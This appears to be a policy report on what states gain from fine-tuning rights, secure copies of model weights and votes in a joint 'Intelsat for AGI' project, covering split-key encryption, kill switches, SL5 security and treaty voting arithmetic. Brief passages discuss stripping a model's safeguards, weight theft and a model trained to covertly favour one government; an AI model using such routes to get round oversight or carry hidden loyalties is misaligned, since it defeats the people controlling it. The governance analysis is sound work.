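Google still offers fine-tuning, but for a model from its lighter Flash line. Its customers have also had to wait for newer models they can tune. A developer replying to Austin's *Request* on Google's forum ran a Korean document-editing service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had scheduled that model's retirement, and the developer could find no newer one to tune. In *Allowlist request*, posted in June, another developer asked Google to add his project to an approved list because he could query Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but not train it.

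The cloud companies allow more fine-tuning of open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) names Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Microsoft offers supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B. These models are much smaller than the frontier ones, but a state that tunes them on its own machines can keep using them after a provider retires them.

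### What fine-tuning changes well, and what it changes poorly

Fine-tuning works best when officials can define the right output fairly easily. Google Cloud recommends supervised fine-tuning for sorting documents into categories, extracting names and other details, and summarising simple text. Much of a ministry's paperwork consists of tasks like these.

Language is harder to improve through training. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, first trained GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the model still could not write grammatical Icelandic. For GPT-4, the company recruited 40 volunteers. The model produced four answers to each prompt, and a volunteer chose the best one and edited it into an ideal answer for use in training. OpenAI claims that this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, gets results with as few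 as 100 examples. After one round, though, GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes in a short answer about babies napping outdoors.

This is a supplier's account of its own project from the GPT-4 period, and it gives sample answers but no scores. The disappointment with GPT-3 is more credible than the rest, since OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate it. Much of Iceland's progress seems to have come from the stronger base model. GPT-3 called Donald Duck "Donaldi Kjáni", or Donaldi the Fool, while GPT-4 used his Icelandic name, Andrés Önd.

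A more systematic test, *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), compared supervised fine-tuning with two kinds of preference training: the human-feedback method and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without building a separate scoring model. Preference training made the summaries more legally accurate than supervised fine-tuning did, but it did not significantly improve the Icelandic, probably because fluency depends on far more text than a tuning set contains. The gain in accuracy would be useful to a court service, but less so to a government trying to protect its language.

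General capability is the hardest thing to add through fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including refining models for specific tasks. So further training can add a lot of ability, but developers do it with resources that a ministry with a few hundred examples doesn't have. A government that tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash on its tax code can expect better answers about tax, but it shouldn't expect the result to be a frontier model.

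The evidence on values is thinner. South Korea could fine-tune a model on a few hundred examples in which the Dokdo islands belong to South Korea, and the model would probably answer a direct question that way. It might still describe the islands as disputed when it captions a map or helps a pupil with an essay on fishing rights, because the examples covered neither task. Officials would have to test for such gaps one by one.

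### Estonia's version of ChatGPT, and the Emirates'

Estonia has the clearest published terms for a government adapting a hosted model. OpenAI announced in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that it was piloting a localised ChatGPT for Estonian students, based on local curricula and teaching methods. By May the education version of ChatGPT had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, though OpenAI (2026) still described localising the tools as the next phase. The company has not explained whether it trains the model on Estonian material or supplies the material with each query, so the case is better evidence of the terms than of how the model is adapted.

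Every localised version remains subject to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. A government may not use a localised version for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localisation may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a country's law requires the model to omit information, the model must tell the user what kind is missing and why.

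These terms limit the state's control, but they also protect its citizens. Estonia's ministry could have ChatGPT explain the Soviet occupation in the vocabulary of a particular school year. If a later government wanted the model to leave out an embarrassing episode, OpenAI would have to refuse or, if the law required the cut, disclose the omission to every pupil who asked. South Korea's ministry would face the same difficulty over its islands, since OpenAI could treat the ministry's preferred answer as a change to the balance of facts.

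The United Arab Emirates may test how far these rules extend. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would speak the local dialect fluently and might restrict content. One person who had worked on the project told him that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The rule about the balance of facts might not stop this, because OpenAI made that promise for consumer products, and a tool for officials might not count as one. The ban on manipulation and persecution would still apply.

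In November Abu Dhabi announced a less contentious way to adapt OpenAI's models. According to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026), the government will translate some of its regulations into machine-readable form, and GPT models running on computers in the UAE will help officials check permits against them. The first pilot covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to a particular rule and remain responsible for the decision. This method is better than fine-tuning for law that changes often, because officials can edit the machine-readable rules without training a model.

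### Why a joint project would ration fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards trained into a model, even when the customer doesn't intend it. Reading the training examples is therefore not enough to judge whether a job is safe. The provider also has to test each tuned model, so its work grows with the number of versions. This gives it a reason to offer fine-tuning only for weaker models or to customers it knows. Safety may not explain every restriction, though. OpenAI's timetable gives no reason for closing its fine-tuning service, and one developer on its forum suspected a shortage of computing power.

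A joint project would have more reason to be cautious, because its best model would presumably be more dangerous than anything customers can tune today. The definition of a secure model in MacAskill's draft treaty could push the project towards refusing every fine-tuning job. That would be stricter than necessary for hosted models, because the project's filters and usage records are separate from the weights and would keep working after a member tuned the model. The project could also shut down a version that behaved badly.

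The project could instead have its own engineers run the fine-tuning jobs. It could start with purposes such as language, national law and health records, test each version before release, and confine some versions to closed government networks. Members would also need to agree on who approves each job. If only the host state's officials decide, they could refuse a rival's request for political reasons and call it a safety decision. A published list of grounds for refusal, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal to the other members would make that harder.

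### Which answers change

Fine-tuning rights mainly let the state adapt the model itself, for the models and purposes that the provider permits. The state also gains some influence over the model's trained behaviour, chiefly its format, terminology and professional habits. To shape the behaviour that comes from the original training, it would need a voice in how the project trains the model.

Fine-tuning leaves the state's data slightly more exposed, because the provider now receives a selected set of the state's files as well as its daily queries. The provider still writes the usage policy and decides who gets the next model, and the state has to tune again for each new model. The provider or the host state can still stop the service, and a cut-off would do more harm than before because a substitute would need the same training before it could take over the work.

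## What does holding the weights in a secure facility add?

A ministry that has fine-tuned a hosted model loses both the model and its fine-tuning if the provider closes its account. A state with a copy of the weights, and enough chips to run it, could keep using the model. The Pentagon is close to this position with the Claude models on its classified networks. An Anthropic official told a court in March that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" there, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026).

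A state can get weights into a secure facility in several ways, some of which give it little more control than an API account.

### Four ways to house a copy

A provider's most cautious option is a sealed copy. The provider installs locked servers in a building on the state's territory, and its own staff run them. The state supplies the land, guards and electricity. It can cut the power, but it cannot open the machines or move the model elsewhere. If the servers must renew a licence over the internet, the provider can shut them down from abroad by refusing renewal.

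With a state-run copy, the provider hands over the weights and the state's engineers run them on a network with no outside connection. The provider can no longer see the queries or stop the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards, and the state could do the same. To prevent the state from doing so, the provider would need a contract, inspections or tamper-resistant hardware.

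Several members could instead keep one copy at a jointly guarded site. They might require two people from different governments to be present whenever anyone opens a server or loads new software. This protects each member against the others' staff, but the site is still in some country's territory, and that country's police could surround it.

In a fourth arrangement, the members encrypt the weights and split them so that no member can use its part alone. The "Intelsat for AGI" plan takes this approach.

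| Arrangement | Who can switch it off? | Who can see the data? | Who can change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy | The provider, or the state by cutting the power | The provider's systems, and its staff if the contract allows | The provider |
| State-run copy | The state | The state | The state, within its agreement with the provider |
| Jointly guarded copy | The members under their agreed rules, or the host state by force | The joint staff, unless members can hide their queries from them | The members together |
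| Split weights | Enough members to block decryption; once the model is running, whoever controls the machines or a kill switch | Whoever runs the data centre | Whoever controls the decrypted copy |

### Six of nine founders

Under Forethought's plan, the project would decrypt the weights only if two-thirds of the nine founding members (six) agreed, so any four could block decryption. The United States could not decrypt the weights alone, and neither could the five English-speaking founders together. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, the four founders chosen for their part in chipmaking, could together block a decryption that the other five wanted.

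The plan does not specify a method, but cryptographers have had one since the 1970s. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret key, which is a large number, and then divide the key into shares.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

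f(x) = 7 + 3x.

The members receive the points f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. A line through a single point can have any value at x = 0, so a member who knows one point learns nothing about the key. Only one line passes through two points, so two members together can draw it and read off the key, 7, at x = 0.

For nine founders and a threshold of six, the computer uses a curve with five random numbers:

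f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

K is the key, and each founder's share is one point on the curve. Six points determine the curve and therefore K. If the computer does the arithmetic in a suitable finite number system, five points leave every value of K possible, so a faster computer would not help anyone with only five shares.

Each of the nine founding countries would hold one share of the decryption key, though the United States would have 52% of the project's ordinary votes. Decryption would take six shares, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders exclude the United States, so its partners could in principle decrypt the model without it. They would also need the encrypted file and a data centre to run the model.

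The members would have to look after the shares for years. If four founders lost theirs, nobody could recover the key. A founder that left the project would keep a working share unless the others issued new shares and destroyed the old ones. The project would also need a new key for every new model.

### What the split protects once the model runs

Forethought recommends splitting the weights "if technically feasible", but the split is hard to maintain once the model is in use. Ordinary AI chips need decrypted weights to calculate an answer. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a model of this size. Once six founders have unlocked the model, the data centre holds the decrypted weights, and four of the founders cannot lock them again.

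The same problem arises earlier, during training, because the weights are created on the training machines before anyone has split them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so a complete, readable copy might well be on American territory on the day training ended. The split is meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres after the project creates AGI. By itself, it protects a model in storage, but a seizure would probably come while the model was in use.

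Better hardware could extend the protection. Each chip would have a built-in identity and could prove to the founders which software it was running. If they approved, they would send their shares of the key in a form that only that chip could read. The chip would rebuild the key and decrypt the weights in its protected memory. If the key expired after a week, four founders could stop the model by declining to renew it.

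Chips on sale in 2026 fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the strongest state attackers. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist, and a government with the machines in its own territory could open them and work on them for as long as it needed. The chips also have no defence against someone who combines several permitted operations to smuggle data out. Correcting these weaknesses takes years of hardware development, so a project would have to give chipmakers its requirements long before it had a model to protect.

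The plan's other safeguard is a set of kill switches in the data centres, which leaders of all the founding members could use. The switches could stop a model that is already running, when the split no longer helps. Forethought does not say whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop a service that Japanese hospitals relied on. If several had to agree, the switches would be harder to misuse but slower to use in an emergency.

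The design of the switch matters as much as who may use it. The host state can disable a switch that waits for a "stop" signal by cutting the cable. If the data centre instead needs a fresh "continue" signal every few days, it would shut down within days of the cable being cut, which makes seizing it less useful. This works only while the weights stay inside the building, since a copy on other machines would not need the signal.

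Kill switches and split weights would make it harder for one state to take the model for itself, and the others would at least see a takeover. They offer much less to a member's tax office that uses the model. They let the member stop others from using the model, but its own use still depends on the data centre and on five other governments.

### Los Alamos and the Pentagon

Real deployments have been simpler. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Keating (2026) reports in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's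 newest reasoning model.

Official statements confirm the deployment. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network and that the machine would also serve the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, published the same news. The laboratory's announcement does not mention the briefcases, so that detail rests on Keating's reporting.

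*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a passage in which one of the staff told Keating he was surprised how fast people became dependent on the model. But moving Venado to the classified network cut off some research projects. This was one reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less secret science.

The announcements leave open whether Los Alamos may fine-tune o3, or keep it if the partnership ends. A state that negotiated for its own copy would want both points in writing.

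The Pentagon's version of Claude is a less clear example, because a cloud provider, Amazon, is an intermediary between the department and Anthropic. Anthropic can deliver an update only if both the government and Amazon approve, AI News reported. In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

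Anthropic's terms of use still applied to the model on those systems. The Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive raised concerns after the military used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Anthropic denied this. Officials told Axios that the military could not be expected to argue with a supplier over individual uses.

The Pentagon later cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). During the dispute, Anthropic had offered to keep its models available for as long as the Pentagon needed to change suppliers. Another supplier might be less helpful, but if the state ran its own copy of the model, the supplier would have to go to court to enforce its terms, and the model would keep running in the meantime.

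Both cases involve American companies and the American government, which does not need an export licence from itself.

### American controls on exporting weights

The Biden administration's short-lived rule on exporting closed weights would have made a state's access depend on its place in an American ranking. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the rule gave eighteen close allies preferential access, almost shut out countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. The eighteen included all eight other founders in the "Intelsat for AGI" plan. Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle group, and some of the strongest criticism came from allies placed there.

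The Trump administration withdrew the rule and did not replace it, but the Commerce Department used the same legal powers for its June letter to Anthropic. Even if a provider does not generally need a licence to send weights to Germany, for example, the department can therefore impose that requirement by letter with almost no notice. Depending on the country, the state may also need American permission to buy the chips for its facility, which Singapore has needed since November.

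The legal argument that using a hosted model is not an export would not help here. It depends on the user never receiving the technology, and a state that takes delivery of the weights clearly receives it.

The United States can stop a provider from sending the next model, but it cannot recall weights that another government already holds on an isolated network. It could still demand them back or punish companies that service the machines. A joint project could reduce the risk of a blocked delivery if American law granted a standing licence for all the project's models when the treaty took effect, so that members did not have to ask again for each one.

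### Servers and electricity for a national copy

A state also needs somewhere to run its copy. Developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes, so Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, serves as an example here. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte (eight bits) each.

The servers have to keep all of this in the chips' fast memory to answer quickly. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes. Two servers would have barely enough memory for the weights, but each conversation in progress needs memory as well, so this estimate assumes four. If each server draws 14 kilowatts, one running copy needs 56 kilowatts before cooling. That copy could be enough for an intelligence unit with a few hundred analysts.

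A whole civil service needs many copies running side by side. Assume that 500,000 officials each send 40 queries in an eight-hour day, as in the hypothetical labour ministry, and that each answer is 500 tokens long. The facility then has to generate 10 billion tokens a day, or about 347,000 a second. If one running copy produces 10,000 tokens a second, and busy periods need twice the average capacity, the number of copies is

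2 × 347,000 / 10,000 ≈ 70.

If the model works through intermediate reasoning steps, each query might take 5,000 tokens and the facility would have to be ten times larger.

| | Short answers | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per query | 500 | 5,000 |
| Running copies | 70 | 695 |
| Servers | 280 | 2,780 |
| Chips | 2,240 | 22,240 |
| Power, with 30% added for cooling and other equipment | 5 megawatts | 51 megawatts |
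| Price at $500,000 per server | $140 million | $1.4 billion |

The speed of 10,000 tokens a second is the least certain assumption, and halving it would double the size of the facility. The estimate also leaves out a backup site. Venado, a large national supercomputer, is roughly the right size for short answers, with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, though these are older than the chips assumed here. Heavy use of reasoning would take about a fifth of one of the European data centres planned for 2027.

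Even the larger facility would cost much less than the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for a single leading training run in 2028. A medium-sized country could afford it, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider control over inference a form of sovereignty that states can achieve even if they cannot train frontier models. For a small country, running one copy of the model for its security services may be more realistic.

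### Guarding the copy against other states

The other members will want to know how well the recipient can protect the weights. The usual measure is the set of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Each level is defined by the strongest attackers that a facility could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the facility could probably stop |
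|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those states |

At SL5 the assumed attacker has up to $1 billion, several years, the infrastructure of a state and the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. A model that could automate AI research would be worth an effort on that scale.

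Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for a task force that includes security staff from the leading AI companies. Their SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. The machines that handle weights sit in a stricter zone within that network, the weight enclave, which occupies a single building and runs only software the organisation has tested and signed. The building follows American rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets, with double-door entrances and shielding against stray electronic signals, and nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone.

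The standard also physically limits how much data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeated every other defence would still need a long time to copy the model. Transfers too large for this limit have to be made on encrypted disks or similar media, much as o3 was delivered to Los Alamos.

These rules suit a weapons laboratory better than a labour ministry. All offices connected to the SL5 network have to meet the SL5 requirements, so a caseworker would need to enter a guarded room to summarise an appeal. If the ministry connected its ordinary computers, the limit on outgoing data would be much less useful. At about four bytes per token, the daily answers to 500,000 officials come to 40 gigabytes, and a channel wide enough to carry them could carry out 2.8 terabytes in 70 days.

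A government may therefore need two systems. Its intelligence and cyber agencies could use the newest model under strict isolation, while its civil service used a less dangerous one on an ordinary government network. The project might agree to weaker security for an older model, since a rival would gain less by stealing it.

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against state attackers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to prevent theft by determined states without a government's help.

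A state-run facility has that help from the start, because the state can vet staff with its own intelligence records and investigate foreign spies. The quality of this protection varies a great deal between countries, though, and each new copy adds risk. If nine facilities each had an independent 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%.

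Attackers would also look for the weakest of the nine. The project could require every recipient to reach, say, SL4 before delivery. Large states with strong intelligence services would qualify first, and smaller members might have to share a guarded site or go without. The members could make this less unfair by using the project's profits to pay for poorer recipients' security.

### How a held copy ages

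The weights of a copy in a secure facility do not change after it arrives, which is partly an advantage. An adapter that the state trains for it will therefore keep working, and no provider can retire the copy before the ministry has tested a replacement. As long as officials keep its documents up to date, it will summarize benefit appeals as well in the third year as in the first.

The loss is relative to newer models, and it can be large. Hastings-Woodhouse compares o3 with its predecessor, o1, which OpenAI had released only months before. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 2% and o3 scored 25%. OpenAI got the 25% with a preview of o3, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later measured the released model at about 10%. By either score, if OpenAI had delivered o1 to Los Alamos and nothing afterwards, the laboratory would have fallen well behind before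 the end of the year.

The gap is dangerous for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski report a test by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which models tried to break into a simulated company network. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from eighteen months earlier. If the improvement was steady, models gained about 80% every six months. A defender who missed two deliveries would be using a model that completes less than a third as many steps as the attackers' model.

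The state also takes over maintenance from the provider. If researchers find a way around the model's safeguards, Anthropic or OpenAI can adjust the filters for hosted customers within days, but the isolated copy keeps the weakness until the state's engineers fix it. They need their own filters and tests for misuse.

A state can slow the ageing of its copy by training it further. With the weights and a national data centre, it could do much more than a ministry that uploads 500 examples to a provider, but it would still be unlikely to keep up with a frontier developer. The project could help by promising each recipient the next model within a fixed time, such as three months after the host state's own agencies get it. The host state could still break that promise, but the recipients would have a working model during the dispute.

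### The six answers for a state-run copy

Once the weights are in its facility, the state decides when the service stops. A foreign government could still degrade the service by blocking spare chips and technical support, but this would take months or years. That delay is the largest gain over hosted access, where the June order took effect in hours.

The state also decides day to day which uses to permit. The provider's contract and any project rules still apply, but the provider can enforce them only by inspecting, suing or withholding the next model. Other members have reason to worry, because a government could use the model against its own population or its neighbours without anyone outside noticing. They might reasonably ask for logs that inspectors can check, though this would reduce the state's privacy.

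Only the state sees the data, unless it agrees to inspections. The state can adapt the model as far as its engineers, computing power and contract allow. With a sealed copy, the provider would keep most of these powers, and the state would gain little beyond keeping its data in the country.

The model's original behaviour still comes from whoever trained it. The state can change some of that behaviour with further training, but it did not choose the original data or rewards and may not know what they were.

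The provider and the host state still control the next model. If they refuse access, a state with its own copy of the current model feels the effects more slowly than a hosted customer does. How long it can manage without a new model depends on the work. Its tax office could use the existing model for years, but its cyber agency would be in trouble after two missed deliveries.

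## What does a voice in training decisions add?

A state with its own copy of the weights can choose how to use the model, but it can influence what the model learns in the original training only if it has a say while the joint project is still deciding what to train and how.

### Choices the project makes before release

A large training run involves thousands of choices. Governments have no reason to care about most of them, such as how engineers divide the work between chips. The choices that matter to a future user concern the training data, the written rules for the model's behaviour, the capabilities the engineers aim for, the tests, any pauses, and the release.

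The training data largely determine which languages and subjects the model knows well. A member that wants the model to write fluent Icelandic should ask for this while the engineers are still collecting text. In the experiments with Icelandic legal summaries, later training made the answers more accurate but did little to improve the Icelandic.

Developers set out how a model should behave in a document called a model spec or a constitution, which covers, for example, when to refuse a request and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Engineers turn this document into example answers and rewards for training, so the finished model's behaviour can differ from the text. The draft treaty for Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would let members vote on constraints on the spec, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. Someone would still have to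 check that the finished model meets those constraints.

The engineers also choose which skills to train hardest. Forethought wants the project to prioritise helpful capabilities over dangerous ones, but governments will disagree about which is which. A cyber agency that defends hospitals may want a model that is very good at finding software flaws, while a country with weak defences may prefer that nobody trains one.

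The project has to decide what to test for, which results would block a release, and how to contain the model during testing. If the results are worrying, someone has to decide whether to interrupt the training run or delay the next one. Finally, the project chooses when to release the model, in what form, and to whom.

A state that had no part in these decisions can change some of their effects afterwards. The entries below are rough because they depend heavily on the model and on the state's engineers and computing power.

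| Decision | What prompts and documents can change | What fine-tuning can change | What a state can change with its own copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Missing facts, one query at a time | Terminology and house style | More, by training on large amounts of national data, at high cost |
| Written rules for behaviour | Tone and format, within the provider's rules | Some habits, if the provider accepts the job | Most habits, including refusals, if the state knows what to look for |
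| Capabilities | Little | Small gains on narrow tasks | Larger gains, but probably not enough to keep up with a frontier developer |
| Tests | Nothing in the project's tests; the state can run its own cases | The same, for its tuned version | The same, and the state can inspect the model's internals |
| Pauses | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, except that it can switch off its own copy |
| Release | Nothing; it can decline to use the model | Nothing | Nothing, except that it can keep its own copy out of use |

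A state that dislikes how a model refuses certain questions can see the problem and, if it has the weights, retrain the model to fix it. But suppose the project's engineers had trained the model to favour one government's interests in a few rare situations, such as a border dispute. The model might pass thousands of ordinary tests, and a state with a full copy would not know there was anything to correct. A member could guard against this much more easily if its own people were present when the engineers wrote the rewards.

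### Notice, consultation, votes and vetoes

Some forms of "voice" give a member very little influence. Suppose the project plans to train its next model to exploit software flaws, and New Zealand objects.

If New Zealand has a right to be informed, the project must tell it about any plan to train a model. New Zealand can't stop the training, but early notice would let it strengthen its own networks or object in public. Notice after the model is finished would be much less useful.

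If New Zealand has a right to be consulted, the project must hear its objection before deciding, but can then go ahead anyway. If it has a vote, its share counts towards the result. If it has a veto, it can stop the plan, either alone or together with a fixed number of other members.

The original Intelsat used several of these at once. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) contains its founding texts of 1964. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), an American company, managed the project under a committee of member states, which had more say over larger contracts. Comsat had to keep the committee informed of its decisions on contracts above $125,000. It had to consult the committee before inviting bids for development or equipment likely to cost more than $500,000, and it needed the committee's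 approval before placing a contract above that amount.

A joint AGI project could do the same with training runs. Its engineers could report small experiments once a month, consult the members before medium-sized runs, and wait for a vote before any run above, say, 10^27 operations, the level at which the draft treaty restricts members' own training. Governments would not have to vote on trivial matters, and the engineers could not finish a frontier model before governments had voted on it.

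A veto only lets a member block decisions, such as the release of a model. To make the engineers add Icelandic text to the training data or run a safety test they don't want to run, the member needs to win a majority vote.

### Counting votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's plan allocates votes by equity. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, countries in good standing have 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale.

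Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, and the United States has 52% of the votes, so it can decide them alone. The other members' votes on these decisions therefore amount to a right to be consulted.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. With 52%, the United States is short by

66.7 − 52 = 14.7 percentage points.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote, and the other founders' 15% is just enough to bring the United States to that threshold. Countries in good standing and the buyers of the last 23% hold 33% between them, a third of a percentage point too little to block a decision. The nine founders can therefore pass any major decision if they agree, even if everyone else objects. The United States can also block any major decision alone, since the others can't reach two-thirds without it.

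This assumes that all the equity carries votes, but companies that buy part of the 23% get none. If companies bought all of it and the remaining shares were the only ones that counted, the American share would be

52 / (52 + 15 + 10) = 52/77 ≈ 67.5%.

That is just over two-thirds, so under the draft treaty the United States could pass major decisions alone, such as setting the limits on the model spec, deploying a model, or publishing the weights.

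The American share would reach two-thirds only if companies owned at least 22 of the 23 points. But each point that a company buys increases the weight of every American vote at no cost to the US Treasury. The plan admits companies worth more than $1 trillion, so an American government that wanted more control could encourage eligible American companies to buy as much as possible.

The same problem could arise on the project's first day. The 23% would go on sale in stages. If unsold equity carries no votes, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes and drop below two-thirds only after other countries buy in. By then the project may have chosen its company and written the first model spec.

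The plan is also unclear about whether the 10% equity share for countries in good standing carries votes. Its voting rule ties votes to equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and these countries are not members. If their shares carry no votes, the American position is stronger.

| Who votes | American share of the votes | Can the United States pass a major decision alone under the draft treaty? |
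|---|---|---|
| All equity, with the 23% in the hands of countries | 52% | No, it needs 14.7 more points |
| All equity except the 23%, because companies own it or nobody has bought it | 52/77 ≈ 67.5% | Yes |
| Members only, with the 23% in the hands of countries | 52/90 ≈ 57.8% | No, it needs 8.9 more points |
| Founders only | 52/67 ≈ 77.6% | Yes |

If the good-standing shares don't vote, companies need to buy only 12 of the 23 points for the United States to reach two-thirds.

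### The clause that is missing from the treaty

The main text of Forethought's note contains a rule that would prevent all this. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. However many votes the United States had, it would need five other founders to agree, and any four of the others could block a decision. Each founder's consent counts equally, so New Zealand's would matter as much as Germany's.

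The draft treaty in the appendix omits the founders' consent and requires only a "supermajority (⅔) vote share". This may be an oversight, since the treaty is supposed to spell out the proposal in the main text. The omission would be serious if governments negotiated from the appendix, because a signed treaty, unlike an explanatory note, would bind the members. They couldn't easily add the clause later, because amending the treaty is itself a major decision, which the United States could block.

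The founders' consent would not help France and India, which aren't founders in this plan. Even if they bought everything on sale, the United States alone could outvote them on ordinary decisions, and the nine founders together could outvote them on major ones.

The list of major decisions is also narrow, with only nine in the draft treaty, such as the choice of company and the timing of deployment. Members would also have to approve, by a two-thirds majority of votes, a responsible scaling policy, which is a set of commitments that ties further development to safety tests. That policy could settle much of what the project tests for and when it must pause.

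The treaty's list leaves out training data, the choice of capabilities, the budget and any pause that the scaling policy doesn't require, so these would be ordinary decisions. If every other member wanted to delay a training run and the United States didn't, the run would go ahead. The members might still refuse to deploy the resulting model, but it would exist, and the United States would host half of the project's computing power.

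### How American votes shrank in the real Intelsat

Intelsat's members had a wider say than members would have in the AGI plan. Intelsat's 1964 agreement listed fourteen matters that the largest member could not settle alone, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the price of using the system. In the AGI plan, the price of access would be an ordinary decision.

The agreement also defined the special majority differently, in relation to the largest member's share of the votes. A decision on one of the fourteen matters needed supporting votes that exceeded that share by at least 12.5 points, so changes in the total number of votes could not give the largest member control. If the AGI project used the same rule, the United States would need 80% of the votes when it held 67.5%, and it would need allies in every row of the table above.

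At the start, the United States had 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2%. The American and British votes together fell short of the margin, but adding France's was enough. A united Europe could block a decision, but on certain urgent matters, such as satellite launches for the first global system, the margin dropped to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the United States could then proceed with their votes and no European support.

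New members reduced everyone's share, but the newcomers' combined quota could not exceed 17%. The American share could therefore fall no lower than

61 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the starting American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex gives 61.0%. The annex is probably right, because a share that started at 60.1% could have dropped below half, and Forethought says the United States had a guaranteed majority.

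The Europeans accepted these terms because the agreement was temporary. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, and the United States traded long-term influence for speed and control over the early choices. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began in 1969, and it took effect in February 1973. *Article IX* of that agreement, included in the space law collection of Japan's space agency, JAXA, tied votes on the board of governors to each member's use of the satellites and capped any governor's share at 40%.

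At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes could pass a substantive decision, or all but three of the governors could, regardless of how many votes they held together. The second route removed the American veto. The board had 27 governors in 1996, so any 24 could overrule the United States. To block them, the United States would have needed three other governors on its side.

By 1996 the American share had shrunk much further, as GAO's *Telecommunications* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, records.

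| Year | American share of the votes | Who managed the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61% | Comsat |
| 1973 | 40% at most | Comsat, during a transition that ended in 1979 |
| 1996 | 19%, still the largest | Intelsat's own director general |

Technical influence shifted more slowly than the votes. Comsat, the manager, also cast the American votes. It recommended which type of satellite to build, selected most contractors and ran the satellites in orbit. It had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed, and the agreement bound the committee to Comsat's existing contracts. The partners of an AGI project would probably be in a similar position. If the project hired OpenAI or Anthropic, it would presumably start from the data and methods the company already had.

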